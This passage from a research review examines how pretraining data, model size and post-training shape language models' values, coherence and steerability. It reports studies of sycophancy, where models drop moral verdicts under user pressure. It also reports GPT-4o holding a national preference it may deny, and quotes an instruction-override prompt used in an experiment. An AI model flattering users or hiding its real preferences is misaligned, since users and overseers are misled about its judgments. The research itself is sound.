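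One-word answers are a very limited test, and a reward model that prefers the word "love" may not favour gentler advice for the teacher. But the experiment isolates the effect of the starting model, which comparisons of finished assistants can't do. It shows that two web-trained base models can differ in their values, and that the difference can persist through a good deal of shared training.

### Three routes to the same values

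Models could agree because they learned from the same pretraining text, because their developers have similar post-training habits, or because some were trained on the outputs of others. Haslett and colleagues consider all three plausible for Chinese models, but can't choose between them because the companies keep their training data secret.

About half of the text on the web is in English, which could give Chinese and American base models a common starting point. Shared sources may make base models similar on most questions, especially those where web authors clearly favor one side, but the contrast between Llama and Gemma shows that they don't make the models identical.

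Post-training alone can also make models agree. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, two different starting models became more alike when trained on the same preferences. Companies rarely use identical data, but many train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, which could explain why Chinese and American models both rate care so highly. This explanation is less convincing for their answers about casual sex or false benefit claims.

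Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a cheap way to copy a stronger model's skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has reportedly identified itself as GPT-4. Distillation could also pass on GPT's values, but it doesn't explain where GPT got them. The political lean of web text, at least, predates the chatbots, since Pythia's corpus dates from 2020 and has the same lean.

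A single dataset can combine these causes. For example, a set of instructions translated from English may reflect both the habits of the company that wrote them and the opinions of a model that helped write the replies.

The cause matters to an Indian developer who wants an assistant closer to Indian opinion. If the main problem is a lack of Indian pretraining text, translating more English instructions won't help. If the main problem is post-training, a few hundred thousand judgments from a broad sample of Indians might be enough, given how far 100,000 pairs moved Llama and Gemma. But if another company's model writes the replies they judge, the four replies they choose between may be versions of the same view.

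## Do larger models have more coherent values?

A developer can also change a model's values without changing its data. Many developers train models of several sizes on much the same text, and a larger model may learn more from it. Its values may be more coherent as a result, which would make it easier to predict some of its choices from others.

### Three options and a ranking

Suppose the teacher can report the bullying, speak to the friend first, or stay silent. A researcher shows a model each pair of these options and asks which is better. The model's preferences are complete if, for every pair, it either prefers one option or judges both equally good. They are transitive if a model that prefers speaking to the friend first over reporting, and reporting over silence, also prefers speaking to the friend first over silence. If it instead prefers silence, the three preferences form a cycle,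 and no ranking can represent them.

A utility function can represent complete and transitive preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Here the numbers could be 2 for speaking first, 1 for reporting and 0 for silence.

Real models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the numbers have to allow for noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treated each option's utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

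P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the gap into a probability. Suppose the averages are 2, 1 and 0, and the noise term under the square root is 1 for every pair. The model then prefers speaking first to reporting 84% of the time, reporting to silence 84% of the time, and speaking first to silence 98% of the time. If the last figure turned out to be 60%, no utilities could fit all three results, even though the majority choices form no cycle. How well the fitted utilities predict new choices is therefore a stricter test of coherence than counting cycles.

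### Fewer contradictions in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

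Higher-scoring models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

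Some of the drop in cycles could come from less noisy choices, without any change in the underlying ranking. In the teacher example, asking each of the three questions once would produce a cycle about 4% of the time. Halving the noise would reduce that to about 0.05% without changing how the model ranks the options. This makes the model's next answer easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the larger model's values are better organised.

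On some tests, small models already score so high that larger ones can't do much better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 1.000 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's frontier models.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on choices they had to act on, rather than hypothetical choices. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and in another, which of two professional tasks to start. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option regardless of its content, and the researchers had to correct the preference scores for this. The experiments also measured preferences about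 work, such as explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, so they provide little evidence about moral priorities.

### What happens when an option improves

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not predict choices about new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by having a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of statements from Mazeika's list. The versions varied how good or bad the outcome was but not the number of things in it. After checks by people and another model, the researchers kept 100 ladders of seven statements each.

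In the teacher's case, the bottom step might be a report that slightly reduces the bullying, and the top step a report that ends it permanently. A model that would sacrifice the friendship for the weaker result should also sacrifice it for the stronger one.

The researchers compared each of the ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. This gave a sequence of seven win rates for each fixed statement. A sequence passed the test, called strict monotonicity, if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 set-ups of ten models, 59.5% of sequences passed on average. The table shows the results for some of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

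| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not available |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the small Llama model did better than the full GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 could reason. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

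When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher, better step 97% of the time. But their choices contradicted each other when they compared each step with something else.

### How far do the two tests disagree?

Ajayi and colleagues' pass rate of 59.5% comes from a much stricter test than the cycle rate below 1%. Each sequence has six steps up, and a fall at any of them fails the whole sequence. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a fall at only about 8% of them. A fall also doesn't have to create a cycle. A model that chooses one step in all 20 trials and the next in 18 fails the test, although it still clearly prefers both to the fixed statement.

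The measure is too lenient in another way. A model that always chose the fixed statement would have a win rate of zero at every step and pass every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any set-up. A flat sequence can be sensible, since no improvement to a kayak should make it preferable to ending a war. But because flat sequences pass, a high pass rate can partly reflect how lopsided the comparisons were.

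Scoring may also explain the worst result, the base version of GLM-4.5's pass rate of only 10.1%. The researchers scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. A rising curve fitted its win rates slightly better than it fitted the average model's, which suggests many of its failures were small.

Despite these caveats, the ladders show contradictions that cycle counts miss, and they weaken the claim that coherence generally grows with scale. They don't refute it, because six of the 16 set-ups and the clearest comparison of sizes come from one model family, GPT-5.4.

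Distillation makes that comparison harder to interpret, because many small models have learned from a larger one. Suppose 60% of writers would report the bully, and the large model recommends reporting in 90% of its answers. A small model trained on the original text learns from a 60–40 split, while one trained on the large model's answers learns from a 90–10 split. The second could be more coherent because its training data contains much less disagreement.

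Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation may make small models more coherent than the models they learn from. They didn't test this, which would require comparing two small models of the same size, one trained on the large model's training data and the other on the large model's answers.

### Stronger preferences, but no steady trend in variety

A model's preferences can be coherent but very weak. It might rank ten values consistently while barely distinguishing the first from the last. Han and colleagues measured how pronounced models' values are by asking models to rate, on a six-point scale, how closely pieces of advice matched their own thoughts. Each piece of advice had appealed to people with particular values, so the researchers could use the ratings to score every model on ten values, including security, tradition and power.

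The variance of these scores was 0.002 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.249 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A typical score was therefore about 0.04 points from the model's average in the smaller model and about half a point in the larger one. The larger model's scores were higher for security (+0.81) than for tradition (−0.78). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the variance rose from 0.011 at 4 billion parameters to 0.079 at 27 billion.

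The trend has exceptions among small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a variance of 0.113, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's 0.108. Its value profile was also odd, with stimulation highest and concern for all people lowest.

A flat profile is also easy to misread as a balanced set of values. Han and colleagues averaged each answer over six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse. If a small model picked the first option every time, its average would be in the middle of the scale for every value. Larger models may have stronger values, or they may just understand the question better.

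Either way, these scores describe default values and not the range that prompts can elicit.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) measured variety more directly in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, although they studied shopping and travel rather than morals. They described a traveller and asked models how likely this person was to fly to each of 300 American airports. Answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 71.6 destinations on average, compared with 29.3 for the 70-billion model and 45.2 for the 405-billion model, so variety fell and then partly recovered as model size increased.

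Each of the three Llama models gave fairly stable top destinations after a few repetitions, but these often differed between models. The two larger models gave the same top destination for only 30% of the travellers, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did so for 5%. Testing one model would therefore have been a poor way to predict another's choices.

Those results seem to conflict with another finding by Mazeika and colleagues, that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. The difference may come from what the models were asked about. Almost everyone would prefer reducing poverty to getting a kayak, so models that understand the question should agree, but there is no similarly obvious answer to where a stranger will fly. Huang and colleagues also found that the two larger models were closer to each other than either was to the smallest, which is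 compatible with some convergence.

The stability of models' factual beliefs shows no consistent link to model size either. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took a belief, such as "Oslo is in Norway", put another statement the model did not reject in front of it, and estimated from the model's activations whether the model still held the belief. A belief's stability is the share of such statements after which the model still holds it.

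In some model families, the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and medicines, but Dies and colleagues did not find this pattern across all families and subjects. The subject mattered more than size. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Facts have correct answers that most writers agree on, unlike many questions of value, so there is even less reason to expect size alone to stabilise a model's values.

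### Coherent in one format, unsteady across formats

A model can pass every test of transitivity and still give advice that depends on how someone asks. Suppose a researcher presents the teacher's three options to a model as a multiple-choice question, a request for advice and an unfinished story. The rankings below are invented.

| Format | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Speak first | Report | Stay silent |
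| Advice | Report | Stay silent | Speak first |
| Story | Stay silent | Speak first | Report |

Each row is internally consistent, but the multiple-choice ranking wouldn't help anyone predict the advice. Pooling the formats creates a cycle, because speaking first ranks above reporting in two formats, reporting ranks above silence in two, and silence ranks above speaking first in two.

A broad corpus can make a model look incoherent even when each of its personas is coherent. This can happen through Condorcet's paradox, from the study of voting. If a third of writers prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B, every writer is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A base model that reproduced the overall split on each pair would have the same cyclical majority preferences. On the persona account, the cycle should disappear once a prompt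 makes clear which kind of author is speaking.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changes of format altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed long passages of computer code before the question. The utilities remained highly correlated, which is good evidence that they are steady in these two models, but every version was still a choice between two options. The correlation can also stay high while many close decisions change, because the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

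Free answers matched the fitted utilities less well. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is much better than random guessing, but predictions based on the ranking would still have been wrong almost 40% of the time.

The gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes can be wider on moral questions. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though according to Mazeika and colleagues, it may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright. Its preferences fit a utility function well, but a user would not have guessed that function from conversation alone.

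Researchers also have to decide how to treat choices that change when the options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that such answers do indicate indifference, because averaging made the utilities predict new choices better. As with Minder and colleagues' small models, averaging is a reasonable way to detect a preference, but it hides how unsteady the visible answers are.

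### What size can tell us about breadth

If a developer trains a small and a large model on the same corpus, any difference between them comes from how much each network can learn from that text. The larger one might distinguish more kinds of author or follow a complicated question better. Comparing the two doesn't show how a more varied corpus would change either model. If the small model learned from the large one's answers, its data was probably narrower too, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

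Comparisons between families also don't isolate the effect of size, because more capable models have often had more pretraining text and better post-training as well as more parameters. Size can also matter for a given measure in one family but not in another, as with how well Gemma's answers fit local values.

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that large models' utilities converge because their pretraining data overlaps. Their experiment can't test this, because all 23 models had been through post-training, which can itself make models agree. A proper test would hold model size and post-training fixed while training one group of models on overlapping text and another on separate collections.

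There is one hint that disagreement in the training data limits coherence at any model size. Without reasoning, the models in Ajayi's study passed the ladder test 68% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 40% of the time on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Reasoning raised the first figure to 89% and hardly changed the other two. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. A devout writer may see a step up the religion ladder as a great improvement while a secular writer sees none, so a model that draws on both could easily waver between steps.

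However, only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could have produced the same result. If the explanation is right, making a model larger will do little to improve its coherence on the questions that most divide the people who wrote its training data, and adding text from more people who disagree could reduce that coherence.

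## How much of the range does post-training remove?

Broad data may teach a base model many viewpoints, but most people only talk to a post-trained model. Developers use post-training to make some answers much more likely than others, so they could pretrain on a broad corpus and still release an assistant that gives every teacher the same advice.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two ways post-training can narrow the range of viewpoints a model expresses. In default collapse, the model's answers concentrate on one viewpoint when the prompt doesn't ask for any. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at expressing other viewpoints even when the prompt asks for them.

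Suppose a base model has the teacher report the bully in 60% of its answers, and the finished assistant recommends reporting in 98%. The assistant's default answers vary less, so its next answer is easier to predict. If it recommends reporting even when asked to give the advice of someone who puts friendship first, post-training has also removed part of the range.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong default

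Much post-training rewards preferred replies and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues use a standard result about where such training ends up if it works perfectly. For any two replies to a prompt,

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where e is about 2.718 and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the old odds of reporting are 60 to 40, and "report" earns one point more than "stay silent". With β at 1, the model recommends reporting 80% of the time. With β at 3 the figure is 97%, and with β at 5 it is 99.6%. A small difference in reward can therefore produce near-certainty.

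The formula applies to each prompt separately. If a user asks for advice from someone who puts friendship first, "stay silent" may get a higher reward, and ideal training would then make that reply more likely. The formula explains why defaults collapse, but it gives no reason to expect a loss of steerability. An experiment is needed to find out whether real training causes one.

### Reading a base model's answers

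Researchers also need to know which values the base model expressed, and questionnaires are a poor way to find out. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of survey answers from two opposed groups. Before training, they gave the multiple-choice questions to three base models. On every set of questions, all three chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not interpret these answers as values, because the models hadn't yet learned to reply with an option number.

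A careless comparison of models before and after post-training could mislead in either direction. Taken at face value, the base models' answers suggest extreme and arbitrary opinions, which post-training would seem to correct. Averaging over both orders of the options would make the same models look evenly divided, and post-training would seem to destroy a balance of views that they never had. Better comparisons let both models write freely, or measure the probability each model assigns to text that people wrote.

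### Playing one person and describing a crowd

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions from a 2019 American survey about the economy. In the emulation task, the model repeatedly answered as one interview participant, in its own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the estimation task, the model estimated the share of people who would choose each option. The models did both tasks for Americans in general and for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants.

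The table shows what share of the answers would have to change to match the real survey results, averaged over all seven populations.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The base models were much better at emulation (answering in character as different people), while two of the three post-trained models were slightly better at estimation (describing public opinion directly). The larger Olmo assistant described public opinion fairly well, but its answers in character, taken together, did not match it. Post-training had narrowed those answers while leaving the model's knowledge of the range of opinion intact.

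The base models' advantage is less impressive in absolute terms. Splitting the answers equally among the four options would give an error of 27.1%, about the same as theirs. But the base models beat the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons on a second measure, which treats "somewhat agree" as a smaller error than "strongly disagree" when the right answer is "strongly agree".

Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between the groups they simulated, making them about twice as large as the real ones, while the base models' differences were about 70% of the real size. But the post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their pairs of neighbouring words, even with extra randomness in the sampling. In terms of the earlier split of variance, post-training seems to have increased the variation between personas and reduced the variation within each one,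 so a user who asks for a Republican view gets a recognisable one, but roughly the same one every time.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the Assistant persona is playing the Republican, so the same persona voices every character. They acknowledge a simpler explanation that doesn't involve personas, which is that post-training makes the output less random.

### Conversations and experiments

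Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast in conversation. They used seven base models and their post-trained versions to continue real dialogues in the human user's place. They scored how closely each model's replies, taken as a whole, matched what people had written, with 1 meaning that the two collections were indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

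The post-trained models stated their preferences too readily in a travel-planning task where each simulated user had a private list of them, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. In one example, when the other speaker asked how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people.

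If values work the same way, an assistant playing a loyal friend will announce its loyalty in the first line. That counts as expressing the viewpoint, but few people who hold it talk that way. The comparison may be a little unfair to the post-trained models, because they received only a short instruction to simulate the user, and a fuller one might have helped.

In the largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts from more than 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and calculated the probability that each model gave to each human response. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

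The gap has grown in Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people, whether because of broader data, more data or better training. Less and less of that improvement has carried over to the assistants.

Binz and colleagues found that models picked the most common human response less often after post-training than before. Overconfidence alone wouldn't cause this, so it can't be the whole explanation. The gap was widest on language and reasoning tasks, where people make mistakes that post-training discourages, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

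Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and other details changed its fit to that person's responses by at most 0.02 standard deviations, for base and post-trained models alike. A short description may therefore not be enough to make any model respond like a particular person. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people's responses on new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before that fine-tuning. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like if the training data rewards human-like responses.

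### One long answer in place of several short ones

In an older study, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that post-training removes less of the range than such comparisons suggest. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to Llama 2, five times each. The base model mostly answered either yes or no. The chat version's answers were about 11 times as long, and most presented both sides.

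A base model might tell the teacher to report in three of five answers and to stay silent in the other two. If the post-trained assistant lays out both options every time, the range is still there within each answer, but a researcher who only compared the five answers with each other would wrongly conclude that post-training had removed it.

On a smaller set of open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues also checked what the chat model left out. When a base model's answer contained information that the chat model's lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer unhelpful. With good examples and a few hints in the prompt, base models could write answers that resembled an assistant's as closely as two assistants' answers resemble each other. These results support the view that post-training mostly selects from what a base model can already do.

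The evidence is weaker for values than for information. GPT-4 is a post-trained assistant, so it may be biased toward balanced answers and rate a blunt, one-sided opinion as unhelpful. An answer can also describe both sides fairly and still end by telling the teacher to report. Lake and colleagues didn't test whether the chat model could argue for one side when asked, which steerability requires.

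### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues tested steerability directly, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each representing one end of a cultural dimension. On one dimension, for example, one option puts the individual first and the other the group. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

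With supervised fine-tuning, the models were choosing the trained side by default on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also lost the ability to take the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. Both effects spread to questions about work and family, and both appeared with two other training methods. With those methods, the models lost more steerability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

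Models lost viewpoints more slowly in free writing than in multiple-choice answers. Some that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training. A viewpoint can therefore seem to be gone on a multiple-choice test when the model can still express it.

A model that fails to take the other side may be unable to identify which option fits the request, or it may identify the option but not choose it. To find out which, the researchers showed the models the same questions and asked which option matched the described viewpoint. When steering failed, the models usually failed to identify the matching option too.

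The researchers then took the Llama models that had almost completely lost recognition and steerability and trained them only to match options to viewpoints. Both abilities recovered to more than 90% after a few updates, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other viewpoint hard to reach but had not erased it. But the recognition and steering prompts had very similar wording, so part of the recovery may have carried over from one task to the other.

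Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that one-sided training can make a viewpoint hard to elicit. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the answer favoured by the opposing political party. Among models trained in two stages, those that leaned Republican after both stages switched on only 2% of questions, those that leaned Democratic after both switched on 14%, and those that were neutral after both switched on 58%. All these models had learned little except how to answer opinion questions, so they may have been poor at following any instruction, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the groups.

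Commercial post-training is much less one-sided than the training in these experiments. It combines many aims, including following instructions from people who disagree with each other. The chat models in Zhang and colleagues' survey gave far more varied answers when asked for diverse values. The experiments show that post-training can remove access to a viewpoint, but not how often this has happened in the assistants people use.

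### Moral distinctions before post-training

Post-training can only narrow a range that already exists, so it matters which values are present in base models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of seven base models and their post-trained versions for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to find a direction for each concern in each model, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

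All five directions distinguished the relevant posts from others in all seven base models, though some of the differences were slight. Post-training made care much more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but made all five concerns less distinct in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Pushing a model's activations along one of these directions also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire. In the Qwen models, the push had two to four times as much effect before post-training as after it. In the smaller Llama and in Mistral, it had far more effect after post-training, so post-training doesn't always make a model's moral concerns harder to move. The weak response of the Llama and Mistral base models may partly reflect trouble with the questionnaire's format, because their answers were taken from the probabilities they gave to its rating options. Responding to a push on activations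 is also a different ability from following a prompt, and ordinary users can't adjust a model's activations.

### Which stage of post-training sets the values?

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' positions on 11 topics through post-training. They fine-tuned the same base models on two popular sets of example conversations. WildChat contains real users' exchanges with a chatbot, and 72% of its replies on these topics were neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and replies, and 67% of its replies on these topics supported the topic.

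After post-training, the models' stances resembled those in the data used to train them. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they could easily give it political leanings without intending to. They could have predicted the direction of the change by measuring the stances in the examples.

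Preference training on two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected replies usually differ in style or length but express nearly the same values. They call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They then made 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides and trained on them with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model. This strongly reinforced a position the model already held but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite one.

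Preference training had a larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant. Researchers tested it at every stage with 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other, then ranked 265 values by how often each prevailed over the others. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during preference training. It changed least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that could be checked automatically.

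Supervised fine-tuning raised safety-related values such as sensitivity to trauma, and preference training lowered them again. This could fit Bhatia and colleagues' explanation if the paired responses in Olmo's preference data differed more in their values than those in the standard datasets. The two studies also measured different things, and a ranking of 265 values can change a lot while a model's stance on immigration stays the same. In several leading models, the ranking depended heavily on how readily the model refused requests.

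The Olmo researchers then tried to predict such changes from the data alone. For each preference pair, they measured how the model's activations differed between the preferred and rejected replies. They averaged these differences over the dataset and compared the average with a direction for each value. The predicted order of changes usually matched the real order better than chance, and using 1% of a dataset gave much the same prediction as using all of it. But many of the values rose and fell with refusals, so the method may have predicted little more than whether the model would become more cautious.

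Reading the training data may not be enough to predict how it will change a model's values. In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, but training on it made Olmo less safe. Even the preferred replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A forecast based only on the pairs would have been wrong about the direction of the change, because the effect of the data depended on Olmo's existing values.

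### How a model learns to give in

An assistant that can adopt other viewpoints on request should still keep its own judgment when a user merely disagrees. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied when models learn to give in without a good reason. They used short moral accounts, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong. A user then said they were fairly confident it was acceptable, and the model gave a second verdict. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark.

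In tests of 741 saved copies of 30 models, from early pretraining to release, the models usually started giving in to the user's opinion before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the effect of the user's opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just after instruction examples entered the data. One small model gave in from its earliest saved copy, while Apertus showed only a small effect until supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 models, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others.

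Predicting which questions a model would give in on was much harder. In the three models described in detail, knowing where a copy from pretraining gave in reduced the error in predicting where the released model would by at most 15%, beyond the reduction from knowing its answers without pressure. For Tülu 3, an openly published assistant built on Llama, knowing where the copy saved after preference training gave in reduced that error by 85%. Knowing where another assistant built on the same base model gave in reduced it by only 19%.

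Someone who tested the base model might therefore guess roughly how often the finished assistant will give in, but would have little idea whether it will give in when a teacher insists that friendship comes first. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept more of the base model's pattern, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning causes much of the change.

### Can developers keep the range?

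Further training can sometimes restore political balance. Liu and colleagues started with 11 models whose leanings ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought all of them back to the middle. With direct preference optimisation, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

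Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by using two models. A base model writes several possible replies, and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The chosen replies were nearly as varied as the base model's, and fewer were irrelevant. But the method was designed for simulating people, and someone who wants advice may not want a random person's opinion. It also needs a base model. The developers of the leading assistants don't provide access to theirs, so nobody outside those companies can check how much range their post-training removes.

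Dierking and colleagues propose changing the training objective itself. The developer sets a target for how often each viewpoint should appear, and training penalises the model for moving away from it. If the penalty is active, the ideal result for each viewpoint is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the penalty is stronger. Suppose ordinary training would make 98% of answers recommend reporting, and the target is 60%. With α at 0.5, the result is about 90%. Among the answers that recommend reporting, the better-written ones stay just as favoured as before, because the penalty only changes the balance between viewpoints.

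In two small tests on a Llama model, this method made the default one-sided on the dimension the researchers rewarded but moved a second dimension closer to its target. The researchers didn't test whether the method preserves steerability. The developer still has to choose the target, and a split taken from the corpus, such as 60–40, could differ greatly from one taken from a national survey.

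## Does broad data make it harder to specify a model's values?

Setting a target share for each viewpoint is one form of value specification, which means stating or demonstrating the values a system should act on. Developers state values in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They demonstrate values with example conversations, such as one in which the Assistant tells a teacher to report a bully. These documents and examples can cover only a small part of the situations the model will encounter. If the specification works, someone who knows them can predict the model's advice in other cases, such as that of a nurse whose friend sleeps through night shifts.

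### The argument from breadth

If post-training selects a persona, there is a simple argument that broad data makes specification harder:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many personas, which agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere.
2. Broader pretraining data teaches a model more personas, including more that fit the examples.
3. Training on the examples can't separate personas that fit them equally well.
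4. The same examples therefore leave a model trained on broader data with more ways to behave in new cases.

The mixture formula shows why the examples can't separate such personas. Suppose one adviser wants teachers to report bullies in order to protect pupils, and another wants it because the staff handbook requires it. Both would give the approved advice in every training example, so each example multiplies the odds between them by one. If the protective adviser starts three times as likely as the rule-follower, it is still three times as likely after a million examples. Their advice would differ only in a case the examples don't cover, such as a handbook that forbids teachers to tell parents about bullying.

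Suppose a broader corpus adds compliance manuals and army regulations, which make the two advisers equally likely. Given the same examples, the model is then equally likely to give either answer about the parents. But if the new text came from child protection charities, it would make the protective answer more certain. The number of personas matters less than how likely each one is and whether they disagree about the new case.

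A developer who knows where the personas disagree can also separate them with few examples. If the protective adviser is nine times as likely as the rule-follower to give the approved answer about the parents, one example moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in the adviser's favor, and two such examples move them to 81 to 1. In the ideal case, each yes-or-no question rules out half the remaining personas, so a thousand times as many personas would require only about ten more questions. Knowing which questions to ask is harder, and a corpus written by more kinds of people probably contains more disagreements the developer hasn't thought of.

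### The same examples can teach different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the first and third premises directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama base model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the Assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these tastes because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason.

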